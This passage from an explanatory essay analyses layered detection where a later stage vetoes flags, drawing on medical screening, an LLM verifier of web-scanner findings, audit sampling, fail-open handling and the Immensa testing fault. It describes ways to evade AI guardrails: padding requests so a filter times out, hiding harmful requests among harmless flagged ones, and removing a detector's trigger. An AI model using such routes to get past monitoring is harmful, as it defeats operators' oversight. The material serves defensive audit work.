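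The positions of the marks support a similar estimate. The AI marked the correct breast in 88% of the interval cancers it flagged. A lucky mark should fall on the wrong breast about half the time, so the 12% of marks on the wrong breast implies that about 24% of the flags were luck. The same reasoning gives 29% for cancers found at the next screening. Kelly and colleagues also found that the AI marked the exact location in only 58% of the interval cancers and 53% of the next-round ones.

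Whether such a flag should stand depends on what happens next. If the system blocks the whole exchange, it stops the harm regardless of what triggered the flag, so the operator should count a lucky flag as a catch. If the flag sends investigators to one particular spot, they may miss the harm elsewhere. Warren's 93 overruled recalls include useful warnings and some that might not have led doctors to the cancer.

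If we count only the 48 women for whom the AI marked at least one cancer, the panels removed about 48 false alarms for each useful warning they canceled. This nearly doubles the break-even point, from 25 unnecessary recalls to 48. The figure is approximate because the location was unknown for nine women.

Lucky flags are also a poor basis for predicting the detector's performance. Anyone who learns what triggers the detector can remove that trigger and leave the harmful part unchanged. An operator who counts only correct verdicts would not anticipate this weakness.

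### The limits of later diagnoses

A cancer diagnosed up to 39 months after a mammogram may not have been visible, or even present, when the image was taken. Radiologists in Switzerland reviewed the screening images of women with interval cancers and found nothing abnormal in 68.9% of them, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Their review can't fully settle whether those cancers were detectable, because an AI might detect signs that radiologists don't recognize.

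The 13 overruled cancers that doctors had found in the original screening are the clearest mistakes in Warren's study, because they were known to be detectable. If only those count, the panels removed 177 false alarms for each cancer they lost. Overruling therefore breaks even if missing one cancer is as harmful as 25, 48 or 177 unnecessary recalls, depending on which cancers a recall could have caught.

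The human comparison is also biased, because the "screen-detected" group includes only cancers that the original arbitration did not dismiss. When Warren's panels arbitrated the same human readings again, they dismissed 26 of those 352 cancers, or 7.4%. The artificial setting may explain some of these dismissals, but they suggest that a different panel would cancel different flags.

A recall doesn't guarantee that doctors find the cancer. In the Swiss program, radiologists had investigated 13.5% of the interval cancers after the earlier screening and missed them. If recalls would have found only half of the cancers the AI correctly warned about, upholding a flag would do half as much good, and the break-even cost would double. Similarly, when an AI system blocks a request, the user may just try again.

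Some studies can't detect bad vetoes because they treat the final decision as the truth. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI to two human readers for 15,356 women in Germany. The AI sent 861 additional cases to the consensus meeting, which recalled 149 of them, and doctors found 10 cancers. The researchers counted the dismissed cases as negative. They reported 100% sensitivity for the two readers and the AI together only because they had no other diagnosis to compare with.

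*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* shows what such a count can miss. A further review prompted by an AI found 11 additional cancers, including four in women whom arbitration had already cleared.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* has the same gap. Radiologists in Germany saw an AI warning on 2,233 mammograms and accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Without follow-up of the 1,156 warnings they rejected, the break-even cost of those warnings is unknown. Operators of AI safeguards face the same problem unless they audit overruled flags.

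### Why a verifier's standalone rates don't carry over

A model's standalone performance can be a poor predictor of how accurately it vetoes another detector's findings. In the web-scanner experiment by Sun and colleagues, GLM-4 missed nothing when it worked alone, but as a verifier it dismissed 16 of the scanner's 70 correct findings.

GLM-4's perfect standalone score was not strong evidence of good judgment, because the model flagged 183 of the 200 test cases, and any detector that flags so many will miss very little. Given its high false-alarm rate, an engineer would also have expected it to dismiss very few findings of any kind.

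As a verifier, the model received the suspicious request and the first 4,096 characters of the website's response. Its prompt specified where to look for evidence and which misleading text to ignore, and required the model to confirm that the evidence was present. A model that must find proof will clear more cases than one that looks for anything suspicious.

Changing the prompt altered the results considerably. With a simpler prompt, GLM-4 dismissed 22 correct findings instead of 16, and still removed 10 false ones. When Sun's team kept the fuller prompt but left out the part about unusual server errors, GLM-4 dismissed 11 correct findings and removed only 5 false ones. The error rates depended on the model, prompt and evidence together, so an engineer can't determine them by testing the model alone.

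The evidence also mattered. With the simpler prompt, GLM-4 removed 10 false findings when given a fresh response from the website and 7 when given the response the scanner had saved. Eight verdicts changed, four of them on real vulnerabilities.

The results by type of vulnerability have similar explanations. GLM-4 dismissed most real SQL injections because a database error can follow either a successful attack or a harmless request that contains database code. A verifier checking for cross-site scripting needs to open the page in a browser, because the page's text can't show whether a hostile script would run. The veto had no effect on command injection and file inclusion, in which an attacker runs commands on the server or makes it load a file. GLM-4 kept all 36 real cases and all five false ones.

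The veto is not always safe for command injection, because changing the first-stage scanner can change which real attacks the verifier cancels. When Sun's team repeated the experiment with a different scanner, the verifier dismissed seven of that scanner's 55 correct findings, and all seven were command injections. The responses to those attacks contained no visible output, so the verifier had nothing to confirm.

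The break-even calculation lets us compare these vetoes with the ones in medicine. The last column assumes that each pair of stages keeps the same error rates when only 1 case in 10,000 is harmful.

| Flags canceled | Real | False | Likelihood ratio | Break-even cost in the study | Break-even cost at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI recalls in breast screening | 93 | 2,307 | 2.5 | 25 | 4,000 |
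| AI fracture findings in injured patients | 57 | 31 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 5,400 |
| First web scanner's findings | 16 | 10 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 4,800 |
| Second web scanner's findings | 7 | 8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 8,800 |

On Sun's test cases, the first scanner's veto did more harm than good unless a missed vulnerability was less serious than a false alarm, and few security teams would accept that it is. But 87 of the 200 cases were real vulnerabilities, whereas most ordinary web traffic is harmless. The same veto could be worthwhile where attacks are rare if its error rates stayed the same, though Sun's results give little reason to expect that they would.

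All four likelihood ratios are above 1, so in each case a canceled flag was still evidence of harm. They are lower than the 10 in the running example mainly because these detectors' flags were weaker evidence to begin with.

The scanner figures are also imprecise. With only 21 false findings from the first scanner, the 95% confidence interval for the share that GLM-4 can remove is 19% to 76%. The improvement from the fuller prompt could easily be due to chance, and Sun's team estimate that they would need about 200 false findings to detect a ten-point difference reliably. They also warn that the models may have seen the two practice websites during training. The experiment shows that standalone rates can fail to hold in a layered system, but it can't be used to estimate how much they usually change.

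### One verdict for several findings

When a security tool combines related findings into one alert, as the web scanner did, a single clearance cancels all of them. If an alert contains nine false findings and one real attack, a reviewer who judges the whole alert must either keep the false findings or dismiss the attack along with them. Judging each finding separately lets the reviewer dismiss only the false ones.

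A reviewer who judges each finding separately can still give them all the same answer, so separate verdicts can produce any result that a group verdict can. They also let the reviewer answer correctly when findings in the group need different answers, which a single group verdict can't do. Sun's team present a proof that grouping can only reduce the choices available, whichever model does the judging.

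They tried six models and up to three prompt styles on the first scanner's grouped alerts. No combination removed more than the 9 false findings mentioned earlier. The second scanner grouped its findings differently, but 26 of its 27 false findings appeared in groups that also contained 4 to 19 real ones. Dismissing any of those groups would have discarded several real vulnerabilities.

The proof doesn't guarantee that separate verdicts will be good. With one prompt, GLM-4 removed 5 false findings and 9 real ones when it judged whole alerts. When it judged findings separately, it removed 10 false and 16 real, which is only a slightly better ratio. Grouping does the most damage when the reviewer could have told the findings apart.

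An operator of an AI service creates the same problem by asking a reviewer to clear a whole session or account. In the running example, about 1 flag in 106 is real. If a session contains ten unrelated flags, there is about a 9% chance that at least one is real. A reviewer who closes the session after finding a harmless question in the first flagged exchange cancels the other nine flags without examining them.

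Performance figures can hide this kind of loss if they use the same groups. In the study of injured patients, the radiologists' detection rate for fractures was 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the AI alone. The gap was only half a point when counted by patient. Similarly, an operator who counts a session as caught when a reviewer confirms one of its flags won't notice that the reviewer dismissed another flag that was also correct.

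Attackers can exploit group verdicts. Someone who knows that one clearance covers the whole session can surround a harmful request with harmless ones that are likely to trigger the detector. The reviewer then sees a long series of false alarms, and the session looks like a curious student's.

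## Measuring what the later stage throws away

The break-even point for a veto depends on how many of the canceled flags were real. Nobody learns this in ordinary operation, because the system lets those exchanges through and mixes them in with a million others. The running example assumes that 9.5 of the roughly 9,500 flags B clears are real, but an operator has to measure that number.

The operator needs B's conditional sensitivity, *c*, which depends only on the harmful exchanges that A flags. Testing B alone won't measure it, as GLM-4's results with the web scanner showed.

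### One test with three sensitivities

In *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) modeled a breast screening trial in which women whose mammogram looked normal then had an MRI. They chose error rates to resemble those of the real tests. Mammography finds 69% of cancers, MRI finds 86%, and both tests miss the same 9%. Subtraction gives the shares found by both tests and by only one.

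| Out of 100 cancers | MRI finds | MRI misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography finds | 64 | 5 | 69 |
| Mammography misses | 22 | 9 | 31 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

MRI has a sensitivity of 86% on all cancers, 71% on those that mammography missed (22 of 31) and 93% on those that mammography found (64 of 69). Doctors would need the 71% figure if they used MRI to recheck normal mammograms, as in the trial, and the 93% figure if they let a clear MRI cancel a suspicious mammogram. The overall 86%, which a product brochure might quote, would be the wrong figure for either use.

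An operator can measure *c* directly by sending known harmful exchanges through the whole stack in order and recording what each stage does. If A flags 950 out of 1,000 and B confirms 855 of those, *c* is 90%, give or take two percentage points. That figure holds for the attacks in the test set. Attackers on the live service may use different ones, so the operator also needs to examine the flags that B cancels there.

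### The labeling trap

Live traffic doesn't come with correct labels. Reviewers often investigate only the flags that B confirmed, because those are the ones the system acted on, and the operator then treats the harms found this way as the total. B's measured sensitivity is then always 100%, because the harms B dismissed are never counted.

In the running example, B confirms 85.5 of A's 95 correct flags. The reviewers find 85.5 harmful exchanges, all flagged by B, so the operator calculates B's score as 85.5 / 85.5, or 100%. If B deteriorated until it confirmed only 10 of the 95, its score would still be 100% (10 / 10). Perfect reviewers wouldn't help, because they would never see the other 85. A also scores 100%, because the reviewers see only exchanges that A flagged.

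The detector's verdict, the filter's verdict and the truth can combine in eight ways. Fanshawe and colleagues describe medical studies that lack counts for two of the eight because doctors investigated only patients who tested positive on at least one test. An operator of an AND cascade who reviews only the flags confirmed by the filter can count just two combinations, the confirmed flags that were correct and those that were false alarms.

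The bad labels can also distort later training and evaluation. If engineers retrain A on them, the 9.5 harmful exchanges that B cleared become examples of harmless traffic, and A may learn to stop flagging similar ones. If engineers use them to compare B with a more sensitive replacement, every harm that only the replacement catches counts as a false alarm. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* describes the same problem in medicine. In one example, a test picked out 43 people with the disease, but only 23 of them had the follow-up test that could confirm it. Only those 23 counted as detections, and the worse of the two tests being compared appeared to be better.

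### Verification bias

Statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive check. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found that 26% had the bias and that their authors hadn't noticed it. Another review found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example. A clinic scans 500 patients, and 100 scans look abnormal. Of those 100 patients, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But the 5 cancers came from a tenth of the patients with normal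 scans, so all 400 probably include about 50 cancers. Scaling up both groups to account for patients who had no biopsy gives a sensitivity of 57%.

In Ringham's model, a woman with two normal results gets a definitive diagnosis only if she chooses preventive surgery, which 10% do. Researchers would therefore learn of 0.9 of the 9 cancers that both tests miss, and would calculate MRI's sensitivity as 22 / 22.9, or 96%. Ringham and colleagues describe this as an inflation of 12%, compared with 14% for a trial of MRI alone. Both percentages use MRI's overall sensitivity of 86% as the true value. The measured figure is about 35% too high when compared with MRI's sensitivity among women with normal mammograms, which is 71%. If no women chose preventive surgery, the measured sensitivity would be 100%.

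Ringham's team studied the retesting of negatives, whereas a veto retests positives, so the 12% doesn't carry over, though the mechanism does. Suppose doctors used MRI to overrule suspicious mammograms, and 10% of the women whose cancers it dismissed later got a diagnosis anyway. The doctors would learn of 0.5 of the 5 dismissed cancers and calculate a sensitivity of 64 / 64.5, or 99%, instead of 93%. This would make the veto's losses seem about nine times smaller than they are.

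Shared misses also have opposite effects on the two designs, as they do under OR and AND. An engineer who takes a conditional sensitivity from the medical literature therefore needs to find out which group the researchers retested.

### Correcting the estimate

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It is the scaling that Cronin and Vickers used: take the share of harmful cases among those someone checked, and apply it to the unchecked cases with the same test result. For a veto,

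estimated harmful clearances = (harms found in sample / sample size) × all clearances.

Suppose reviewers in the running example check all of B's confirmed flags and a random 1,000 of the 9,508 it cleared, and find one harmful exchange in the sample. Without the correction, B's conditional sensitivity is 85.5 / 86.5, or 99%. With the correction, that exchange counts as 9.5, and the sensitivity is 85.5 / 95, or 90%, which is the correct value.

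That result depends on chance, though. The estimate would have been 82% if the sample had contained two harmful exchanges and 75% if it had contained three. About a third of such samples would contain none, giving an estimate of 100%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this. In their example, the corrected sensitivity is 77% if the 40 biopsies find two cancers, 87% if they find one and 100% if they find none. They also cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have cut to 70%. By contrast, the corrected sensitivity in a heart-scan study with 32 known misses barely changed when they varied that count by seven or eight.

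The correction also assumes that, among cases with the same test result, chance determined which ones were checked. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that doctors often choose patients based on factors besides the test result, such as medical history. Researchers can then use multiple imputation, which fills in each missing diagnosis several times with plausible values based on similar patients and combines the results. This works only if the records contain whatever influenced the choice, and no one can test that from the same records. De Groot's team recommend recalculating under different assumptions about the missing information.

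An operator can avoid most of this difficulty by reading a random sample of canceled flags. Doctors can't ethically biopsy random healthy people, but reading these flags does no harm beyond the intrusion on users' privacy.

### How many canceled flags to check

Suppose reviewers check 300 of the canceled flags at random and find no harm. If a share *r* of the canceled flags are truly harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% until *r* reaches about 3/*n*, which here is 1%. One percent of the 9,500 canceled flags is 95, the same as the total number of harmful exchanges A caught in the running example. So 300 clean checks can't rule out that B cancels as many real harms as A flags.

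The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes. The third column assumes that reviewers also found 85.5 harmful exchanges among the flags B confirmed. The last column shows how often the sample would include no correct flags if B had canceled 10 of them.

| Canceled flags checked, none harmful | Harms B may still have canceled | Lowest plausible value of *c* | Chance of a clean sample if B canceled 10 |
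|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 285 | 23% | 90% |
| 300 | 95 | 47% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 75% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 9.5 | 90% | 2% |

Bounding the loss at about 10 correct flags therefore takes about 3,000 checks that find none. The exact number is closer to 2,500, because a sample that large covers more than a quarter of the canceled flags. But if B cancels about 10 correct flags, 3,000 checks will probably find about three of them. Finding three would be consistent with any total from 3 to about 24.

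At two minutes each, 3,000 checks take 100 hours, almost a third of the about 317 hours that B's veto saves reviewers per million exchanges. The audit takes up a smaller share of the saving at a bigger service. With ten million exchanges and the same error rates, 3,000 clean checks still show that *c* is at least about 90%, because the calculation depends much more on the sample size than on the amount of traffic. A small service can pool samples from several months, as long as it hasn't changed the model, the prompt or a threshold during that time.

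Reviewers will find more harm per hour if they start with the canceled flags that A scored highest, but they can't apply the rate of harm they find there to the rest. If the top 950 contain 7 harmful exchanges, scaling up to all 9,500 would suggest 70 instead of 9.5. The operator should estimate each score range separately and add the estimates. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* does the equivalent for three screening tests, grouping patients by their combination of results.

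The auditor makes mistakes too. If it wrongly calls 1% of harmless exchanges harmful, it will report about 30 false positives in a sample of 3,000, alongside perhaps three harmful exchanges, so someone has to check its reports. Misses are harder to notice. If the auditor is the same model as B, it will tend to clear the same exchanges B did, so an audit that finds nothing harmful is only weak evidence that B missed nothing. The operator can mix known harmful exchanges into the audit queue to see how many the auditor catches.

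Canceled flags also need as thorough a check as confirmed ones. De Groot and colleagues discuss a test for elbow fractures in which patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray and patients who tested negative a phone call a week or so later. The test seemed good enough to rule out fractures. When de Groot's team used only X-ray results, including those of 181 patients who had an X-ray despite testing negative, the test fell short of the 97% reliability the researchers wanted for a negative result. An operator who investigates confirmed flags in depth but waits for complaints about canceled ones is checking the two groups just as unequally.

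An audit of this kind can't measure what A misses. A clears 989,906 exchanges, and even if the operator checked 3,000 of them and found none harmful, about 990 could still be harmful. The operator has to estimate A's sensitivity from a test set and can use the audit only to measure B's share of the misses.

### Exemptions that leave no trace

Developers usually test only a guardrail's detector, but the running system also includes every allowlist, ignore list, confidence threshold and length exemption that can weaken the detector's verdict. If the system doesn't record the flags these cancel, reviewers can't sample them or work out the combined miss rate from the logs. Some developers measure the combination, as Anthropic did when it published error rates for both stages of auto mode, but a user who adds an exemption afterwards changes those rates.

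Two open-source projects had closed gaps of this kind by August 2026. Retire.js scans web applications for software libraries with known security flaws. It downloads its list of flaws from the internet, and its "insecure" option makes it accept the download even if the server's security certificate is invalid. Someone who tampered with the connection could then supply a list with entries missing. Reports used to look the same whether the option was on or off, so readers couldn't tell which setting the scan had used.

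According to Retire.js' *Changelog*, version 5.5.0 began listing the sources of the vulnerability data, and version 5.6.0 added an entry for ignored certificate errors to the reports that other programs read. The maintainer did not change the on-screen output, since the person reading it has just chosen to ignore those errors. The entry appears only when that option is on, so if it is missing, the option may have been off or the report may have come from an older version. The entry shows that certificate errors would be ignored, but not whether any occurred.

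Langfuse, a platform that records what AI applications do, had a similar gap in its built-in agent. Some of the agent's actions needed a person's approval, but the code waived this without logging the waiver if an action matched a name prefix, an allowlist or a role's permissions. Version 4.18.0 labels each action as approved by a person, an earlier authorization in the conversation, or a policy.

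Neither project became stricter. Retire.js still accepts invalid certificates when the option is on, and Langfuse still approves the same actions automatically. That probably made the changes easy to accept, since asking for a record doesn't require anyone to agree that an exemption is wrong. Retire.js's maintainer had rejected an earlier complaint because the option was working as intended, and Langfuse's developers merged their change within nineteen minutes.

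An engineer can look for the same gap by extending the veto test described earlier to compare records as well as actions. The engineer runs a case with the exemption on and again with it off. If the action changes but the records don't, the system has a veto that auditors can't find.

Even software built for safety testing can leave such gaps. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's tool for evaluating AI models, can require approval before an agent acts. According to its *Tool Approval* documentation, when agents run their own tools outside Inspect, the log omits approvals by the built-in automatic approver, so developers who want a complete record should use a different one. A logged approval also doesn't always mean that the agent carried out the action.

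### Cases that no one could evaluate

Sometimes a stage returns no verdict because it timed out, refused to read the material or couldn't open a file. Many systems record this as "safe". Tools that test AI systems with simulated attacks often record it as "attack failed", which *Agentic Security* calls the most consequential defect its team encountered. The team confirmed the defect in PyRIT, a widely used tool of this kind.

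Suppose the scorer can't evaluate a share *u*₁ of the successful attacks and a share *u*₀ of the failed ones. If the tool counts all of them as failures, then

measured likelihood ratio = true likelihood ratio × (1 − *u*₁) / (1 − *u*₀).

The scorer from the earlier example flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If it can't evaluate 30% of the successes and 5% of the failures, the measured sensitivity drops to 63% and the likelihood ratio to 2.2. Out of 50 successful attacks, the team would hear about 31 or 32 instead of 45, and the system under test would look safer than it is. If *u*₁ and *u*₀ are equal, the likelihood ratio doesn't change, but the measured sensitivity still falls.

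*Agentic Security* gives a reason to expect *u*₁ to be larger. Responses that a provider blocks, that break off partway, or that hedge while partly complying are more likely than most to come from attacks that were working, so the missing results would be concentrated among the most serious cases.

In a stack with a veto, logging timeouts as clearances mixes two problems. Suppose the later filter, B, times out on 19 of detector A's 95 correct flags, confirms 68 and clears 8. If the timeouts count as clearances, B's conditional sensitivity appears to be 72%, and engineers may rewrite its prompt when the real fault is a time limit. B confirmed 90% of the flags it judged. If the log omits the timeouts, the operator sees the 90% and overlooks 19 harmful exchanges that may have gone through.

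*Agentic Security* addresses this with a third verdict, "unscoreable", which it reports separately. This verdict also applies if the judge runs out of budget or changes its answer when the instructions are reworded. Researchers can still correct for verification bias when there is a third category. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* treats suspect results as their own group in an assessment of a breast cancer test and applies Begg and Greenes' scaling to that group.

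### The minimum log

For every flag that A raises, the system should record at least:

- both stages' verdicts, with "no verdict" as a separate value
- both scores, and the thresholds in force at the time
- who or what cleared the flag, down to the reviewer, the model version or the specific rule
- the reason for clearing it
- what the system then did.

The operator also has to keep the exchange itself, or an auditor will have nothing to check. In the running example, only about 1% of exchanges need such a record.

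Reviewers can sample canceled flags only if the log records both verdicts. The scores let them sample the most suspicious flags more heavily and then correct for the uneven sampling. Recording the exact rule matters because a label such as "policy" could cover dozens of exemptions, one of which may account for most of the losses. The log also shows the share of flags that B cancels, and a sudden change in that share can reveal a fault.

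The reason field is the easiest to fill with something useless. Each approval in Inspect has a decision and an explanation, but the automatic approver always gives the explanation "Automatic decision." A useful entry would name the evidence, for example "the user asked for this file to be deleted", so that an auditor can check whether the user made that request.

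## What happens when the deciding stage breaks

All the error rates so far describe a stage that is working but sometimes reaches the wrong verdict. A fault occurs when the stage itself breaks down because it times out, crashes, runs with the wrong settings or receives a file it can't open. In the running example, B's errors cancel about 10 of the 95 correct flags that A raises, but a fault in B can cancel all 95 for as long as it lasts. The tests that gave B its 90% sensitivity don't measure this risk, because B was working when engineers ran them.

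### When no answer counts as a clearance

*Countermind* (2025), a design for layered defenses around language models, describes the two usual ways to handle a fault. When a component crashes or loses its database connection, a system that fails closed blocks the request, while one that fails open continues without the component. *Countermind* uses "fail-safe" as another name for fail-closed, but the two can differ. In a fail-safe design, a fault triggers the protective action, which isn't always blocking. For example, if a robot arm is pressing on someone's hand when its safety check crashes, the arm should still be able to let go.

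Under a veto, the effect of a fault depends on whether the system treats "no answer" as a clearance or as a flag. The table shows both settings for the million exchanges, assuming that B's faults occur at random.

| State of B | No answer counts as | Harms missed out of 100 | Harmless exchanges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | | 14.5 | 500 |
| Fails on 1% of A's flags | clearance | 15.4 | 495 |
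| Fails on 1% of A's flags | flag | 14.4 | 595 |
| Completely down | clearance | 100 | 0 |
| Completely down | flag | 5 | 9,999 |

Occasional random timeouts barely matter under either setting. In a complete outage, the system misses either 5% of the harm or all of it, depending on the setting. Under an OR rule, the same outage would do little damage even if no response counted as a clearance, because A's flags would still block.

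Faults may not be random, though. An attacker who can make B time out, perhaps by padding a request, causes a complete outage for that request. If the system treats a missing answer from B as a clearance, the attacker no longer needs to fool B.

The break-even calculation gives another reason to distinguish between B returning nothing and B clearing an exchange. After A flags an exchange and B clears it, the odds of harm are about 1 to 1,000. If B returns nothing, and is equally likely to fail on harmful and harmless exchanges, the odds remain 1 to 105, the same as after A's flag. An operator who considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore accept B's clearances but let A's flag stand when B returns nothing.

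Programmers often mishandle failures in the deciding stage. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) examines an optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, that uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The check fails open, meaning that it allows the action if the model's reply is empty, the program can't parse the reply, or the request fails. Five of the six paths through the code end in "allow". Two later guards would block the action if a checker crashed, but they don't trigger because the earlier code has already turned the failure into an ordinary "allow". The study looks for mismatches between what programs request from a model and how they handle the reply, and it attributes 44% of the verdicts it classes as conflicting to fail-open handling.

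A developer who calls a filter can make the same mistake. Microsoft advises developers who use its content filter to check that the result contains no error object. A program that looks only for a "filtered" label could treat a filter error as a clean result.

### Voting in safety engineering

Engineers who design emergency shutdowns for chemical plants have worked on this problem for decades. A plant might have several pressure sensors, each of which can vote to stop the process (a "trip"). In the engineers' notation, the first number is how many devices must vote for a trip and the second is how many there are (Kenexis, *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting*, 2018). One-of-two is therefore an OR rule, and two-of-two is an AND rule.

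A plant can fail to trip in an emergency, or it can trip for no reason. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives formulas for both failures in the arrangements covered by the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511. For independent channels, the arithmetic is the same as for independent stages, with breakdowns in place of misses. If each channel (a sensor and its wiring) fails to respond with probability *p*, the chance of a missed trip is *p*² under one-of-two, about 2*p* under two-of-two and 3*p*² − 2*p*³ under two-of-three. If *p* is instead the chance that a channel trips without cause, the chance of a spurious trip is about 2*p* under one-of-two, *p*² under two-of-two and again 3*p*² − 2*p*³ under two-of-three.

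These formulas assume that channels fail separately, but a power cut or a bad calibration can disable two at once. Engineers allow for this with a common-cause share, β, the fraction of faults that hit every channel together. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) treats that fraction as if the system had only one channel. Leaving aside details of test timing, the chance of a missed trip under one-of-two becomes

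((1 − β) *p*)² + β*p*.

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 10%, this is 0.000081 + 0.001, or about 0.0011. The second channel reduces only the first term, which is now less than a tenth of the total.

| Arrangement | Missed trips, independent | Spurious trips, independent | Missed trips, 10% common cause | Spurious trips, 10% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One-of-two | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0011 | 0.019 |
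| Two-of-two | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.019 | 0.0011 |
| Two-of-three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |

PTQ (2024), a trade journal for oil refiners, has a similar comparison. Two-of-three voting does well on both missed and spurious trips, though according to PTQ it is no better than one-of-two on missed trips or two-of-two on spurious ones. When 10% of failures have a common cause, the three-channel system also loses most of its advantage over a single channel, because a shared fault defeats any number of identical channels.

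PTQ puts missed trips under one-of-two at 0.00013 instead of 0.0001 because of the test schedule. If engineers test both channels on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test, so even independent faults overlap more often than each channel's average chance of being broken would imply.

A hard veto is a two-of-two arrangement, in which the system blocks only if both stages flag. If a broken stage counts as a clearance, adding the second stage, B, roughly doubles the chance that a fault will stop the system from blocking. Plant operators might accept that in return for fewer needless shutdowns, but they wouldn't consider the second sensor a backup. The common-cause share covers only breakdowns, not the errors that working stages have in common.

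Whether anyone notices a fault matters as much as how often it happens. Ye explains that some designers set a plant to trip whenever its diagnostics detect a dangerous fault, which replaces a possible missed trip with a spurious one. Counting a timeout as a flag is the same choice. Neither measure helps with hidden faults, because the broken stage keeps returning verdicts that look normal.

### Immensa's negative tests

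A hidden fault of this kind affected England's COVID testing in the autumn of 2021. Anyone who tested positive on a rapid home test had to take a laboratory PCR test to confirm the result. A negative PCR result overruled the rapid test.

The government had hired a private company, Immensa, to process some of these tests in Wolverhampton. According to the UK Health Security Agency's *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*, Immensa's staff had set the wrong threshold for a positive result. The laboratory processed about 417,000 tests between 2 September and 12 October. The agency expected about 52,000 of them to be positive, but Immensa reported only 9,000. The agency first estimated that 43,000 results were wrongly negative and later revised this to 39,000. Not all of these were vetoes, because some people had taken a PCR test without a positive rapid test first.

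Failing closed would not have helped with Immensa's laboratory, because the laboratory returned definite but wrong negatives rather than no results. Fetzer (2021), in *Measuring the Epidemiological Impact of a False Negative*, describes how officials counted a positive rapid test as a case unless a negative PCR test followed within 72 hours. Missing PCR results would therefore have left those cases in the count, but the false negatives removed real cases from it.

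In *Epidemiological impact of a large number of incorrect negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (2022), Hounsome, Herr and colleagues estimated the damage by comparing the worst-affected areas, in South West England, with similar places that had sent few tests to Immensa. They attribute about 55,000 extra infections, 680 hospital admissions and just over 20 deaths to the fault. The estimates for admissions and deaths are very uncertain, and their ranges include zero, but the researchers find it implausible that so many infections put nobody in hospital.

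Estimates of the infections caused by each wrong result also vary. Fetzer puts the figure between 0.6 and 1.6. Hounsome's team first estimated just over 2, then lowered this to about 1.5 in the peer-reviewed version, *Epidemiological impact of a large number of false negative SARS-CoV-2 test results* (Hounsome, Herr and colleagues, 2024). A person with a wrong negative may be more of a risk than someone with symptoms who never took a test, because the untested person might stay at home anyway.

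The wrong threshold was the immediate cause, but weak oversight left it uncorrected for longer. Early in the pandemic, NHS Test and Trace, which awarded the contracts, had replaced the usual laboratory accreditation with its own quick checks, and it had no plan to switch back. Several of its teams looked into the complaints separately. UKHSA's investigators found no single gap in contracting or monitoring that, if closed, would certainly have prevented the mistake.

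### The overrule rate as a fault signal

The fault eventually came to light because people kept reporting positive rapid tests that were then overruled by negative PCR tests. NHS Test and Trace declared a formal incident on 22 September, but it took until 12 October to trace the problem to Immensa and suspend testing there. UKHSA's investigators concluded that information already available could have led to the laboratory sooner.

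Some of the warning signs appeared in published statistics. Fetzer found that the share of positive rapid tests contradicted by PCR rose from about 9% to 18% across England. By Hounsome's counts, Immensa processed under 4% of the country's PCR tests, so unless it received an unusually large share of the confirmatory ones, something else must have contributed to the rise.

The problem was much clearer when results were broken down by laboratory. Only 2.4% of Immensa's samples were positive, compared with 11.3% at the other laboratories. UKHSA (2022) responded to the incident by monitoring laboratory performance daily and looking for unexplained differences in positive rates. An operator of AI safeguards could similarly track how often each model version, rule and reviewer cancels a flag.

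The signal is weaker when most flags are false. In England, PCR tests normally upheld about 91% of positive rapid tests, so the loss of real positives showed up quickly. In the running example, B already cancels 94.2% of A's flags. If B stopped working completely and the system treated its lack of response as clearance, the cancellation rate would jump to 100% and confirmed flags would fall from about 585 to zero. But if a bad update made B clear every harmful exchange while it handled harmless ones as before, the rate would rise only to 95.0%. Confirmed flags would fall from about 585 to 500, which an operator could easily mistake for normal weekly variation.

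Regular tests with known harmful exchanges can catch that second fault. Plant engineers call such a check a proof test. The 61508 Association gives the share of time that a channel with hidden faults spends broken as

λ*T* / 2,

where λ is the number of faults per year and *T* is the time between tests in years. A fault that begins at a random moment lasts half an interval on average before a test finds it. The formula leaves out repair time. If B develops two hidden faults a year, it is broken about 8% of the time with monthly tests and 0.3% of the time with daily ones. The test cases have to resemble the exchanges that the fault affects, and they have to pass through the live system with its current settings.

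### One second without braking in Tempe

Sometimes the stage that fails to respond is a person. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

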